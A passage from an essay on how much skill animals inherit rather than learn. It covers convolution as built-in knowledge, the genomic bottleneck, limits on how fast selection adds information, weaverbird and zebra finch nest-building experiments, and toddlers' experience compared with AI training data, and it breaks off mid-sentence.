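
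Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the celebrated learning systems still depended on human design. His best example is the convolutional network, the type behind the sudden improvement in image recognition around 2012. Its early layers pass the same small filter over every part of the picture, so a cat in one corner activates it in the same way as a cat in the middle. Engineers built this in, so the network did not have to learn it.

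Reusing one small filter across an image greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. A layer that turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into another grid of the same size would need $50{,}176^2$, or about 2.5 billion, weights if every output could depend on every pixel in its own way. A layer that applies the same three-by-three filter everywhere needs nine weights.

Brooks recounts in his 2025 essay that the design also drew on biology. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Speech systems similarly drew on knowledge of human hearing. Before any learning took place, engineers commonly cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. Many of these techniques came from telephone engineers, who had worked out how much of a voice they could remove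 while keeping it intelligible to listeners.

The reply is strongest for images and weaker elsewhere. Sutton had already conceded that modern vision networks keep convolution and some related assumptions, but later systems needed fewer. In 2020 Google researchers cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with very little built in about how images work. It did worse than a good convolutional network when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. That year, Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 also learned to process speech from the raw sound wave. So the built-in knowledge was a valuable shortcut, but a network with enough data could largely replace it.

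Brooks also applies his argument to language models, where it fits less well. These models split text into about 50,000 kinds of fragment, called tokens, and represent each as a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). By his own account, programs learn both the fragments and the numbers from text. People supplied the general scheme and writing itself, which already reduces speech to a few symbols. Those are large contributions from culture, but they don't copy the human senses.

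He also objects that Sutton ignores the other work people do, such as labelling pictures and choosing the layout of the network. This is true, but how much human effort AI takes is a separate question from whether machines must repeat evolution. Convolution shows how little effort it can take to borrow from evolution. About twenty years after Hubel and Wiesel's first experiments, Fukushima had turned a product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution into a design that other people could copy. But someone had to find it in animals first, and Sloman and Chappell say this has not yet happened for spatial reasoning.

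His point about energy is harder to answer for robots. He wrote that a self-driving car in 2019 needed about 2,500 watts for its computers, compared with 20 for a human brain. A data centre can tolerate that inefficiency, but a household robot runs on a battery. At the car's rate, its computers alone would drain a one-kilowatt-hour battery in 24 minutes, while a brain could run on it for two days. Chips have since become more efficient, and a robot can send some of its computing to a distant machine, but it can't wait long for a reply when a cup is slipping from its grip.

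Engineers can use data in place of some of what evolution built in, as they did for images, and copy other parts, as Fukushima did. Few recordings of touch exist, so a robot that handles objects will probably need more of the right assumptions from the start.

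## How much of a skill a genome can carry

An animal gets most of its starting assumptions from its genome, the full sequence of its DNA. The genome is very small compared with the brain it helps build, which limits what evolution could store in it.

Human DNA is about three billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, and picking one of four takes two bits:

$$3\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

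The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons affect one another. Recording the strength of each in a single byte would take

$$10^{14}\times 1\ \text{byte} = 100\ \text{terabytes}$$

which is about 130,000 times more than the genome can hold.

Published figures for the size of the genome differ, mainly because people count the letters differently. If Anyone Builds It's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, gives 750 megabytes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, gives 3 gigabytes, the size of a text file that uses one byte for each letter. Erdil gives 400 megabytes without showing his working, though one bit per base pair would come to 375. He also says that human genomes compress to about 4 megabytes, because people's DNA is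 nearly identical. That compression requires a reference genome to compare with, so the figure measures how much people differ and gives little indication of how much information it takes to build one. The choice of figure hardly matters here, since 100 terabytes is more than 30,000 times the largest.

The usable amount may be well below 750 megabytes. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) notes that biologists can detect selection in less than 15% of the human genome, and that even there several different sequences would often do the same job. It adds that the remaining DNA could still hold a considerable amount of information in total, spread thinly over many positions. Only part of the genome's information can specify the brain, because the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body and keep every cell alive.

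### Rules instead of lists

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). He measures the brain's side differently, by the number of bits a genome would need to list every connection. Each entry would have to identify the neuron at the other end, and picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits. For 100 trillion connections this comes to $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, not counting the bits needed to record each connection's strength.

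A very small animal's genome has room to specify all the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which needs only $302^2$, or about 91,000, bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

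Larger brains must therefore grow by rules. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire up a simple grid of any size. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) makes the same inference, that development follows orderly rules and is not simply a "look-up table". Zador's other example of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That rule takes one sentence to state but an enormous amount of computation to carry out, so the length of a rule doesn't indicate how much work or experience is needed to apply it.

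The genome also doesn't have to contain what a growing animal's surroundings reliably supply, such as gravity, light and usually a parent. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* calls genomic "encoding" a metaphor, because even making a protein depends on normal conditions outside the genome.

Zador claims that such rules produce most animal behavior, and that the search for a cleverer learning algorithm has distracted AI researchers from this. He points out that a colt walks within hours and that spiders are ready to hunt from birth, so neither has had time to learn much. His best evidence comes from deer mice, because fostering pups separates the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

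He also explains why selection would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both perform equally well as adults, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. The result can reverse if learning leads to better adult performance. This may happen in unpredictable conditions, where Sloman and Chappell also expect animals to learn.

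Many skills are partly inherited and partly learned. When young rats first leave the nest to explore an open space, cells in the hippocampus already begin to respond to particular places, but which places they respond to depends on where the rat goes. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they still have to learn to recognize individuals.

Erdil starts from the same mismatch but concludes that most of the brain's content must come from learning, with the genome adding little beyond a design, a way of learning and some basic instincts. Erdil and Zador disagree partly about which animals to look at. Zador calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal, which makes his case weaker for toddlers than for spiders. The disagreement also involves the factual question of how much a network can do before it has learned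 anything if a short set of rules has to produce all its connections.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador and three colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used one network to do a task and a much smaller one to act as its genome. They gave every neuron in the large network a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules by which real neurons recognise each other. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

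The team briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as possible. They used the small network to generate a new large one and repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits. They wanted to know how well a newly generated network performs before any training.

| Task | Compression | Before any learning | After full training without compression |
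|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | — |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | — |

Guessing would be correct 10% of the time on both the digits and the photographs. The digit network had 636,010 adjustable values, while the genome that reached 94% accuracy on the digits had 1,973. A short description can therefore produce a network that works immediately, which is what Zador needed to show.

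The compression also seems to have improved some of the solutions. Without it, the simulated cheetah often earned its reward by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, while the compressed versions ran normally. When the experimenters increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered much sooner. This may be because a small genome has no room for odd tricks that work only under one set of conditions.

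Other results gave Zador's argument less support. Networks grown from a genome started at a higher level than the others but then learned at the same rate. A genome evolved for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. One evolved for photographs helped with recognising house numbers as much as copying all the original weights would have, although it was 92 times smaller. The benefit came from the early layers, which pick out simple features. Using the genome for only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from nothing.

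The experiment also uses a shortcut that biology lacks. After each round, the genome receives the weights the large network just learned, as if children inherited the skills their parents had practised. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and argue that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution. But natural selection depends only on which animals have more offspring, so the result shows that compact genomes for these tasks exist but doesn't show how hard it would be for them to evolve.

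The brain would need far more compression than any of these networks achieved. SciTechDaily quotes a remark from the study's announcement that puts it at 400,000-fold, over a hundred times the best ratio in the table. Larger networks may compress better, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. However, some of the high ratios may reflect redundancy in the original networks, since engineers can often delete 90% of an artificial network's weights with little loss. The only task that involves controlling a body has the lowest ratio in the table, but a single simulated animal is weak evidence that movement is harder to compress.

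### How fast selection can add information

A genome with room for 750 megabytes need not be full. Several researchers have asked how quickly natural selection could fill it.

The simplest argument counts deaths. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so a process that discards half the candidates supplies at most one bit. If two parents have 16 children and 2 survive, selection has kept one in eight, or three bits' worth. Yudkowsky used this example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a more careful version that he first published in 1995. He measures information in the traits of a whole species. If half the animals have blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. With $n$ offspring per pair, he argues, the long-run gain is less than about

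$$\log_2 \frac{n}{2}\ \text{bits per generation}$$

This total covers every trait, from teeth to immunity. For illustration, Worden allots the brain a tenth of a bit per generation over the roughly 100 million generations since the first animals with complex eyes. That limits the inherited design of any animal's brain to 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, about the size of a long novel.

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer with a model that Worden describes in order to attack it. Each animal in the model has a genome of $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If a genome has 10,000 positions set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}/2 = 50$. The fitter half averages about 40 more good positions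 than the whole population, so one round of deaths raises the average by about 40.

Later gains depend on whether the animals reproduce sexually. If each child is a copy of one parent, the descendants of the best few animals soon take over, leaving little variation for selection to act on until new mutations arise. MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation in that case. If two parents shuffle their genes, good variants from different animals can end up in the same child, the variation recovers, and selection can repeat the gain. The rate is then of the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, which would be up to 10,000 for $G = 10^8$.

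*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains the same effect through harmful mutations. An animal that dies young tends to carry more of them than average, so one death removes many at once. Yudkowsky added a correction to his essay when a simulation with shuffled genes failed to match the limit he had claimed. A second programmer's version suggested that selection could maintain far more information, perhaps enough for the entire human genome to be meaningful.

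Worden replies that fitness does not add up in this way. In a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme has to work, so their effects multiply, and the chain is useless if one is missing. He is right about the missing enzyme, but multiplication alone does not justify his limit. If every good variant improves an animal's chances by 1%, the animals with the most good variants are still the fittest, and the less fit half contains the same animals as it would if the effects added. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with multiplicative fitness, using 1,000 positions and only 40 individuals. Weak selection kept the population 88 bits away from where chance alone would have taken it, with very little difference in fitness between individuals.

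His objection works better for designs whose parts are useless on their own. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. The chance of getting all 40 right at random is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps. He assumes ten steps of four bits, each spreading for about 130 generations before the next begins, which makes 1,300 generations. But as with Yudkowsky's mutations, the times add up only where one step depends on another, and nobody knows how much of the brain's design required such steps.

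Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit, which explains why the earlier ones were so strict. They compare where a population ends up with where it would have ended up without selection, and measure the difference in bits. The gain per generation cannot exceed

$$k\,N\,C$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $C$ measures how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are, and $k$ is 2 for sexual reproduction. The factor $N$ is the important difference from Worden. Very strong selection, in which only carriers of a new variant breed, fixes the variant in one generation but uses up the whole of $C$ on a single choice. Weak selection on many variants at once changes the final outcome at a much lower cost.

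With a population of 10,000 and $C = 0.03$, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add 75 megabytes, a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Gains also depend on new mutations because, as *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011) points out, shuffling can only use existing variants, and improvement soon stops without new ones. *Deep Differences* is too confident when it says that selection on human ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation, because the mathematical limit is much higher, though the true rate may well have been that low.

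The uncertainty matters most for explaining what sets humans apart. The human brain grew rapidly over about two million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. At Worden's rate of a tenth of a bit per generation, that is 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte), about as much as a paragraph of text. At 600 bits per generation, it is 6 megabytes. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that language must rest mainly on existing abilities. Zador thinks the step from mouse to human may be smaller than the step from today's AI to a mouse. The higher rate would leave more room for new human instincts, though still very little compared with what one person learns.

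### What would fit

A few megabytes is a lot of space for instructions. It could specify which brain regions exist, how they connect, and the rules by which synapses change with experience. It could also specify what an animal finds rewarding and when different parts of its brain develop.

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to the reward part. In his interview with Patel, he observes that machine learning favours simple loss functions, such as a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text. Marblestone's hunch is that evolution put its complexity into many different loss functions, for different parts of the brain, and switches them on at different ages. One way to write this down is

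$$L(t) = \sum_i a_i(t)\,L_i$$

where each $L_i$ is a separate goal and $a_i(t)$ says how much it counts at age $t$. An infant's early goals might include finding faces and meeting people's eyes, which then make it easier to learn to talk. The formula would be a curriculum, and the genome would contain the curriculum without the lessons.

Patel noted that this might explain how such a small genome can be enough. A reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand lines of 60 characters each take up 60 kilobytes, about 5% of even Worden's 1.25 megabytes.

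The genome can't list most of the things people come to care about, because evolution couldn't have anticipated them. To explain how people come to care about them anyway, Marblestone draws on Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part, in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, has crude senses that might make a child flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her. Another region learns to predict the flinch from whatever else the child knows. Over time, it comes to make that prediction at the sight of a web, and then at the word "spider", which no gene could have specified. Only a tiny part of the response is inborn, and learning extends it to cases that never arose during evolution.

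The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Researchers have mapped the types of cell in the mouse brain and found many more unusual ones in the steering regions than in the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does much of the learning. Marblestone argues that inborn circuits need distinctive cells because each cell has to connect to the right partner without learning, whereas the cortex repeats much the same pattern. But the hypothalamus, one of the steering regions, also controls hunger, body temperature and hormones, so we would expect it to contain many specialised cells whether or not they also help train the cortex. Marblestone says nobody yet knows how these cells connect or what they all do, and he could not tell Patel how much of the genome specifies them.

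Marblestone and Shuvaev's team also describe different things a genome could pass on. Shuvaev's team compressed finished wiring and got networks that performed well from the start but learned no faster. Marblestone's loss functions would help a newborn little on her first day but a great deal over the following years. A colt looks like the first case and a child looks more like the second, which fits Sloman and Chappell's distinction between preset skills and skills that develop in stages.

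### Short descriptions and hard searches

Each generation inherits less than a gigabyte through the genome, so most of the detail of what its ancestors saw and did must have been lost. Moravec's claim that the brain holds a billion years of experience therefore cannot be right as a statement about quantity. The 2024 language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 405 gigabytes, more than 500 times the capacity of the genome. Pretraining may play the same part for a machine as evolution does for an animal, but it can provide far more knowledge, so a newborn's advantage must lie in something other than the amount it inherits.

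The genome's contribution to a skill could be a small number of very good assumptions. Engineers already use one of these, convolution, and Zador thinks studying animal brains may reveal many more. He also argues that only a machine built like a brain could match human abilities, because those abilities are a specialised set. The genomic bottleneck, the limit on how much information a genome can carry, does not support this claim, and machines that do research-level mathematics with a quite different structure are evidence against it.

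What evolution produced can be very hard for engineers to rediscover, even though the genome is small. There are about a trillion possible descriptions only 40 bits long, and most are useless. If Marblestone is right, a programmer who had the brain's list of loss functions could type it in within days. Without the list, she has to guess which goals to include, train a system on each guess and see what it becomes. Evolution ran that kind of search on real bodies for hundreds of millions of years.

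The list of weaverbird movements that Collias and Collias followed by hand would take up a few kilobytes, so a bird could plausibly inherit something like it. The list leaves out the control of eye, foot and bill needed to make those movements, and we don't know how much information that control requires. How much of it the genome has to supply depends on how much a young male learns by handling grass.

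## How birds come to build nests

A young male village weaver learns a great deal by handling grass, but he starts with movements and preferences that he doesn't need to learn from other birds. The best evidence for both claims is still a 1964 study by Collias and Collias. They hatched about 30 young in outdoor aviaries and left half with their parents, where they could handle reed grass. They took the other half from the nest at five to seven days old, before their eyes had opened, and reared them by hand without nest material.

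The hand-reared birds still found material to weave. A bird would often pin a protesting cage-mate's wing under its foot and try to weave the feathers. Many of these feathers were yellow or olive-green, so the birds had some experience of grass-coloured strands, and Collias and Collias concede that the control was far from perfect.

### Preferences that come before practice

At seven to ten months old, the birds got equal numbers of toothpicks in six colours. Seven hand-reared birds chose green 488 times out of 871, or 56%, compared with 17% expected by chance. Six aviary-reared birds chose green 34% of the time, largely because they also liked yellow.

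Four hand-reared males chose green toothpicks 38% of the time in their first two days of testing, 71% in the next two and 79% in the two after that. The toothpicks differed only in colour, so the green ones were presumably no better for building. The increase therefore looks more like an inherited preference that needed a little exposure to emerge than like trial-and-error learning.

Hand-reared males also picked up flexible plastic strips 427 times and stiff ones of the same shape and weight 287 times, and they preferred the longest strips. Choosing flexible strips 60 per cent of the time is a weak preference, but over many attempts it means a young male practises more with material he can weave.

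### Learning to weave

When the surviving males were almost a year old, Collias and Collias put three hand-reared and three aviary-reared ones in identical aviaries, separated by a cloth partition so that neither group could watch the other. In the first week, the aviary-reared males wove palm strips well, while the hand-reared ones did not manage a single stitch. The experimenters then counted the strips of reed grass each group carried and wove in three and a half hours of observation, and repeated the count in November, after all the birds had had a constant supply of grass for about three months.

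| | Strips carried | Share woven |
|---|---|---|
| Aviary-reared, August | 73 | 62% |
| Hand-reared, August | 69 | 26% |
| Aviary-reared, November | 95 | 77% |
| Hand-reared, November | 158 | 52% |

A nest contains 300 woven strips. If every woven strip stayed in place, a bird that wove 26% of the strips he carried would have to fetch about 1,150 to build one nest, and a bird that wove 77% would need about 390. In the three months of practice, two of the hand-reared males built two nests between them, and the three aviary-reared males built eleven, all of about the same quality.

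Collias and Collias report that the November difference was no longer statistically significant, but with three birds in each group, the lack of significance means very little. There are 20 ways to split six birds into two groups of three, so even if every aviary-reared male had outperformed every hand-reared one, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so the hand-reared males were improving but had probably not caught up.

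The inexperienced birds mostly lacked order and timing. When they first encountered grass, they could already choose a suitable strip, hold it under a foot, work the bill along to one end and poke that end at a perch. But they pulled strips out again before fastening them, or didn't push them through far enough to stop them springing back. One male wove 36 stitches over five daily sessions and undid all of them. Collias and Collias called this the "Penelope act", after the wife in the *Odyssey* who unpicks her weaving every night. Tearing a strip from a leaf also took practice, because beginners perched in unstable places, took too wide a bite or tore in the wrong direction.

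Simpler nests seem to need less of this. Collias and Collias cite an experiment by the ethologist Robert Hinde in which three female canaries, reared without normal nest material, built large, tidy cups as soon as they received some. Canaries press short pieces of material into a cup and don't have to fasten long, springy strips to twigs.

### A weaver with nobody to copy

Collias and Collias tested whether a male weaverbird needs another bird to copy in order to build a nest. They reared one male in their home for more than two years without letting him see another weaverbird, but gave him nest material from an early age. At five and a half months he wove his first stitch and immediately pulled it loose. He left a strip in place at six months, made a ring at eleven and finished a nest at one year. They saw no difference between his later nests and those of other males his age.

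One bird is enough to show that a male *can* learn to build without seeing it done, but it doesn't rule out that watching others helps. Two males in the aviary wove their first strips by four months and one week, more than a month earlier than this bird did. They may have learned from watching, or the aviary may have been a better place to practise. Living with other males can also slow a bird's learning, because dominant males steal strips from subordinate ones, which then get less practice.

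This development fits fairly well with Sloman and Chappell's idea that skills are built in stages. Collias and Collias trace the handling of strips to the way a two-week-old chick nibbles the sheaths off its new feathers. After leaving the nest, the young spend much of the day picking up all sorts of objects, and do so at least as much as the young of any other species the researchers had reared.

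### How much wild weavers differ

If each male inherited his own detailed plan, his nests should resemble one another more than they resemble other males' nests. Biologists measure this as repeatability:

$$R = \frac{s_A^2}{s_A^2 + s_W^2}$$

Here $s_A^2$ is the variance among males and $s_W^2$ is the variance among nests by the same male. An $R$ of 1 means each male's nests are identical to one another but differ from other males' nests. In *Repeatability of nest morphology in African weaver birds*, Walsh, Hansell and colleagues (2010) found low but significant repeatability in southern masked weavers and no significant repeatability in village weavers. They conclude that experience has plenty of room to shape the nest.

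I think the low figures are weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because repeatability only measures differences between males. If every male inherited the same plan and the grass and twigs varied, $R$ would be zero even though the plan was entirely innate. Comparisons between species show signs of shared inheritance. *Variation in nest-building behaviour in birds* measured museum nests from 55 species and found that closely related species build similar nests, and that their nests vary by similar amounts.

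Changes within one male's lifetime are better evidence. In the 2010 study, males of both species built shorter and lighter nests as they built more of them. Walsh, Hansell and colleagues filmed seven southern masked weavers in Botswana for *Individuality in nest building* (2011) and found that males dropped grass less often as they gained experience. The researchers attribute most of the change to increasing dexterity and leave open whether the birds were also learning anything more abstract.

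Village weavers may have individual building styles that don't show up in measurements of a nest's size. Bailey, Backes and colleagues (2015), in *Image analysis of weaverbird nests reveals signature weave textures*, had a computer match photographs of 23 nests to the six males that built them, using only the texture of the weave. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The method that did best across all their sets of nests was right for 10 of the 23, or 43%. Another method reached 70% on these nests, but the team tried 465 methods, and the best of that many will look good partly by luck. The texture also doesn't show the source of a style, which could be the male's build, his habits or the grass near his tree.

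Researchers also have not settled whether each stage of a nest simply cues the next. In *Are elaborate bird nests built using simple rules?*, Walsh, Hansell and colleagues (2013) watched 18 southern masked weavers complete their nests and found that neither simple local cues nor a fixed sequence of actions explained how the birds did it.

### Finding out which material works

Zebra finches, small Australian songbirds that build readily in cages, are easier to experiment on. The male chooses the nest material. Bailey, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Physical cognition*, took 24 pairs that had never bred and gave them 100 pieces of cotton string, either stiff or flexible. After each male had started a nest, they offered him both types and recorded his first ten choices. Males that had used flexible string then chose stiff string 88% of the time. Males that had used stiff string showed no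 preference.

All the males then built a complete nest with either stiff or flexible string. Afterwards, whichever type they had used, they chose stiff string 89% of the time on average, up from 70% before. Stiff string appears to be better for nest building. Males that roofed their nests needed an average of 469 pieces of stiff string or 800 of flexible string, though only 14 males built roofs.

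The birds seem to have judged the string by their experience of building with it rather than by whether they raised chicks. Males that had raised chicks preferred stiff string about as strongly as males that had failed, and raising chicks in a flexible-string nest did not make males prefer flexible string. Colour may work differently. In an earlier experiment that Bailey and colleagues cite, males that raised young in a nest of a colour they had disliked then switched to that colour. This difference makes some sense, because a bird can learn how stiff string is by handling it, but cannot learn that way whether its colour is a good one.

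The evidence for learning is incomplete because nobody measured which string the adults preferred before they built anything. The team did test 28 of the birds' sons before their first proper nest, and the sons already chose stiff string 84% of the time. The string they had grown up with made no difference, and they did not share their fathers' preferences. Either the preference is innate or the sons had picked it up as juveniles, when each cage of seven or eight birds had received 600 to 700 pieces of string to play with. The difference between the two groups of adults still shows that building changes what a male chooses.

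Whittaker, Nolet-Mulholland and colleagues (2023) report in *Zebra finches have style* that experienced finches build less varied nests than beginners and use less material. With experience, finches also get better at choosing material to suit the size of the nest's entrance hole, according to *The role of cognition in nesting*.

*No Sex‐Differences in Learning Trap‐Gap Problems in Zebra Finches*, from November 2025, tested male and female finches on pulling food trays through gaps, where the bird had to pick the tray or the gap that would fit. Males learned no better than females, although fitting pieces into a nest is the male's job. This is slight evidence against Sloman's view that nest-building is a sign of general spatial understanding, though females may need the same understanding for other reasons.

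### Copying a familiar bird

In *Social learning in nest-building birds*, Guillette, Scott and Healy (2016) tested whether first-time builders copy other birds. They tied bundles of pink and orange string to a male's cage and noted which colour he spent more time with. He then watched another male add 50 pieces of the other colour to a half-built nest. Finally, they blocked his view again and gave him a nest cup and 25 pieces of each colour.

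Eight males watched a bird they had shared a cage with for nine months. Their median interest in the demonstrated colour was 9% beforehand, but the median male then built entirely with it. Ten other males watched a stranger, and their median stayed at about 5%. They had evidently paid attention, since seven of the ten touched the stranger's colour first, but only three put it in the nest first.

A male can learn from a nest without seeing it built. In *Social learning about construction behaviour via an artefact*, finches that looked at a finished nest in their less-liked colour lost their original preference, while those that looked at a cage without a nest kept it. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches*, published in February 2026, varied the number of nearby nests in a male's less-liked colour from none to four. As its title indicates, both the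 neighbours' nests and the male's own taste affected his choice.

These experiments are convincing evidence of copying, but the birds copied only a colour. None of them learned how to fasten a strip or close a roof by watching.

### Do sparrow-weavers have building traditions?

The best candidate for a building tradition in birds comes from white-browed sparrow-weavers in the Kalahari Desert, which Maria Tello-Ramos, Susan Healy and colleagues described in *Science* in August 2024. These birds live in groups of two to 14, mostly a breeding pair and their grown offspring. Each bird sleeps alone in a roost, a grass tube shaped like an upside-down U with an entrance at one end and an exit at the other. Several birds build each roost together.

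Popular Science's *Birds have ‘culture.’ Just look at these nests* reports that the team measured 444 structures built by 43 groups within an area about two kilometres across. Tube lengths and diameters varied significantly more between groups than within them, and some groups' roosts were up to 20 centimetres longer than others'. The differences lasted for the two or three years of the study.

The researchers then tested whether inheritance or local conditions, rather than culture, could explain the styles. Related groups did not build alike, and neither did near neighbours, which would share local conditions, according to the University of St Andrews' *Avian architects* (2024). Temperature, wind speed, tree height, body size, relatedness and distance together explained less than 3% of the pattern.

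The other 97% includes measurement error, because a messy grass tube is hard to measure, and the effects of anything the team did not record, so not all of it can be attributed to culture. Tello-Ramos lists the availability of material and the experience of individual birds among the things still to investigate. Vanya Rohwer, an ornithologist at Cornell who was not involved, told Popular Science that the correlations showing consistency within groups "aren't mind-blowing". In Michigan Public's *When birds build nests, they're also building a culture* (2024), Tello-Ramos says cautiously, "It might be that we're seeing a tradition."

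Scientific American reports that birds joining from outside adapted to the group's style, which is the strongest hint of copying. But up to eight birds may work on one roost, so it's hard to know what a newcomer would have built alone. Because groups can last for more than a decade, a style could also persist for three years simply because the same birds keep building.

Swapping eggs between groups with long tubes and groups with short ones would be a much better test, as fostering was for deer mouse burrows, but the result might support neither side. In blue tits, *Nest size is predicted by female identity and the local environment* found that the size of a female's nest was unrelated to the size of her genetic mother's nest or her foster mother's. A bird can apparently have consistent habits that she neither inherited from her mother nor learned in the nest.

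Blue tits may still copy as adults. On Corsica, females in the same area use similar plants in their nests, and the differences between areas aren't fully explained by which plants are available. *Animal culture research should include avian nest construction* suggests that neighbours copy one another, and notes that females visit other blue tits' nests up to about 40 times. As with the finches' string and the sparrow-weavers' tubes, any tradition here concerns which version of a nest to build. None of this work shows that birds need tradition to build nests at all, or that they improve a design over generations.

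### What an engineer would have to supply

The hand-reared weavers could barely fasten a strip at almost a year old, having had no grass to work on, which is evidence that nest building is not pure instinct. Engineers can instead credit too much to learning. *Human-like machine learning* (Mastorakis, 2018) presents the weaverbird as an example of self-learning and self-correction, with a certain understanding of physics, that machine learning had yet to match. The isolated male did teach himself, but he was hardly a general learner. He had an inborn urge to poke strands into things, and other males raised without grass preferred strands of the right colour, length and flexibility. Collias and Collias describe the process as practice "channelized by specific response tendencies".

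An engineer would have to give a machine a body, some starting biases and feedback from the material for it to learn the way a weaverbird does. The body must be able to sense when a strip is coming loose, or the machine won't learn from practice.

The biases look easy to specify by comparison, now that ornithologists have written them down. The hardest may be the urge to keep going. The isolated male poked and pulled at strips for half a year before one stayed in place, and took another half year to build a nest, so he must have kept working without the reward of anything like a finished product.

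Birds get feedback on their building over several timescales. A strip of grass falls out within seconds, a roof takes hundreds of pieces over days, and chicks fledge or die weeks later. The finches' choice of string suggests that birds learn much of the skill from the quicker feedback. This is encouraging for engineers, since a machine can't wait a season for each lesson. But the quicker feedback depends on how real grass behaves, so a machine that practiced in a crude simulation would learn the wrong habits.

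A village weaver doesn't need to copy another bird to build a nest, but nobody knows how much its inherited biases reduce the practice it needs. Collias and Collias could withhold grass from their weavers but couldn't remove the urge to weave it, so they had no birds with plenty of practice and no biases for comparison, and nobody has had one since. Researchers could make the comparison with a robot by training the same arm on real grass with and without the weaver's preferences and poking movement, then counting how many strips each version went through before one stayed in place.

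## How much experience toddlers and machines need

Two kinds of experiment help to show whether people and animals really learn from less experience than machines, or only start with better assumptions. Researchers cannot remove an animal's innate tendencies, such as a weaverbird's urge to weave, but they can give a neural network roughly the experience of a child or a newly hatched chick and see what it learns. They can also hide the cues that adults rely on in an unfamiliar video game.

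### Steps, falls and words

Toddlers learn to walk through a lot of practice. Adolph and colleagues filmed more than 130 infants in their playroom and another 15 at home, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mini marathons*. It gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, calculated by multiplying hourly averages by six hours of activity. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* uses a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day. Even at that rate, a child takes about 1.6 million steps in the first six months of walking.

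This practice doesn't always carry over to a new way of moving. In an earlier experiment, Adolph put new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope. A few weeks before, as experienced crawlers, they had slid down such slopes safely. This time, they stood up, walked over the edge and fell about half the time, and an experimenter had to rescue them.

Walking is a poor example of learning from little experience, because toddlers make many mistakes while learning it. They can make so many because most falls have little consequence. Watanabe (2020), in *Common Ground*, reports from a lecture by Adolph that neither the baby nor the caregiver reacts to 91% of falls, and that babies typically go back to what they were doing within two seconds. Walking is also useful immediately, because beginners travel farther and faster than expert crawlers and fall about as often.

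The gap between people and machines looks far larger for language. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 2.1\times10^{8}$$

or about 200 million words. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For 10 and 100 trillion, the ratios are

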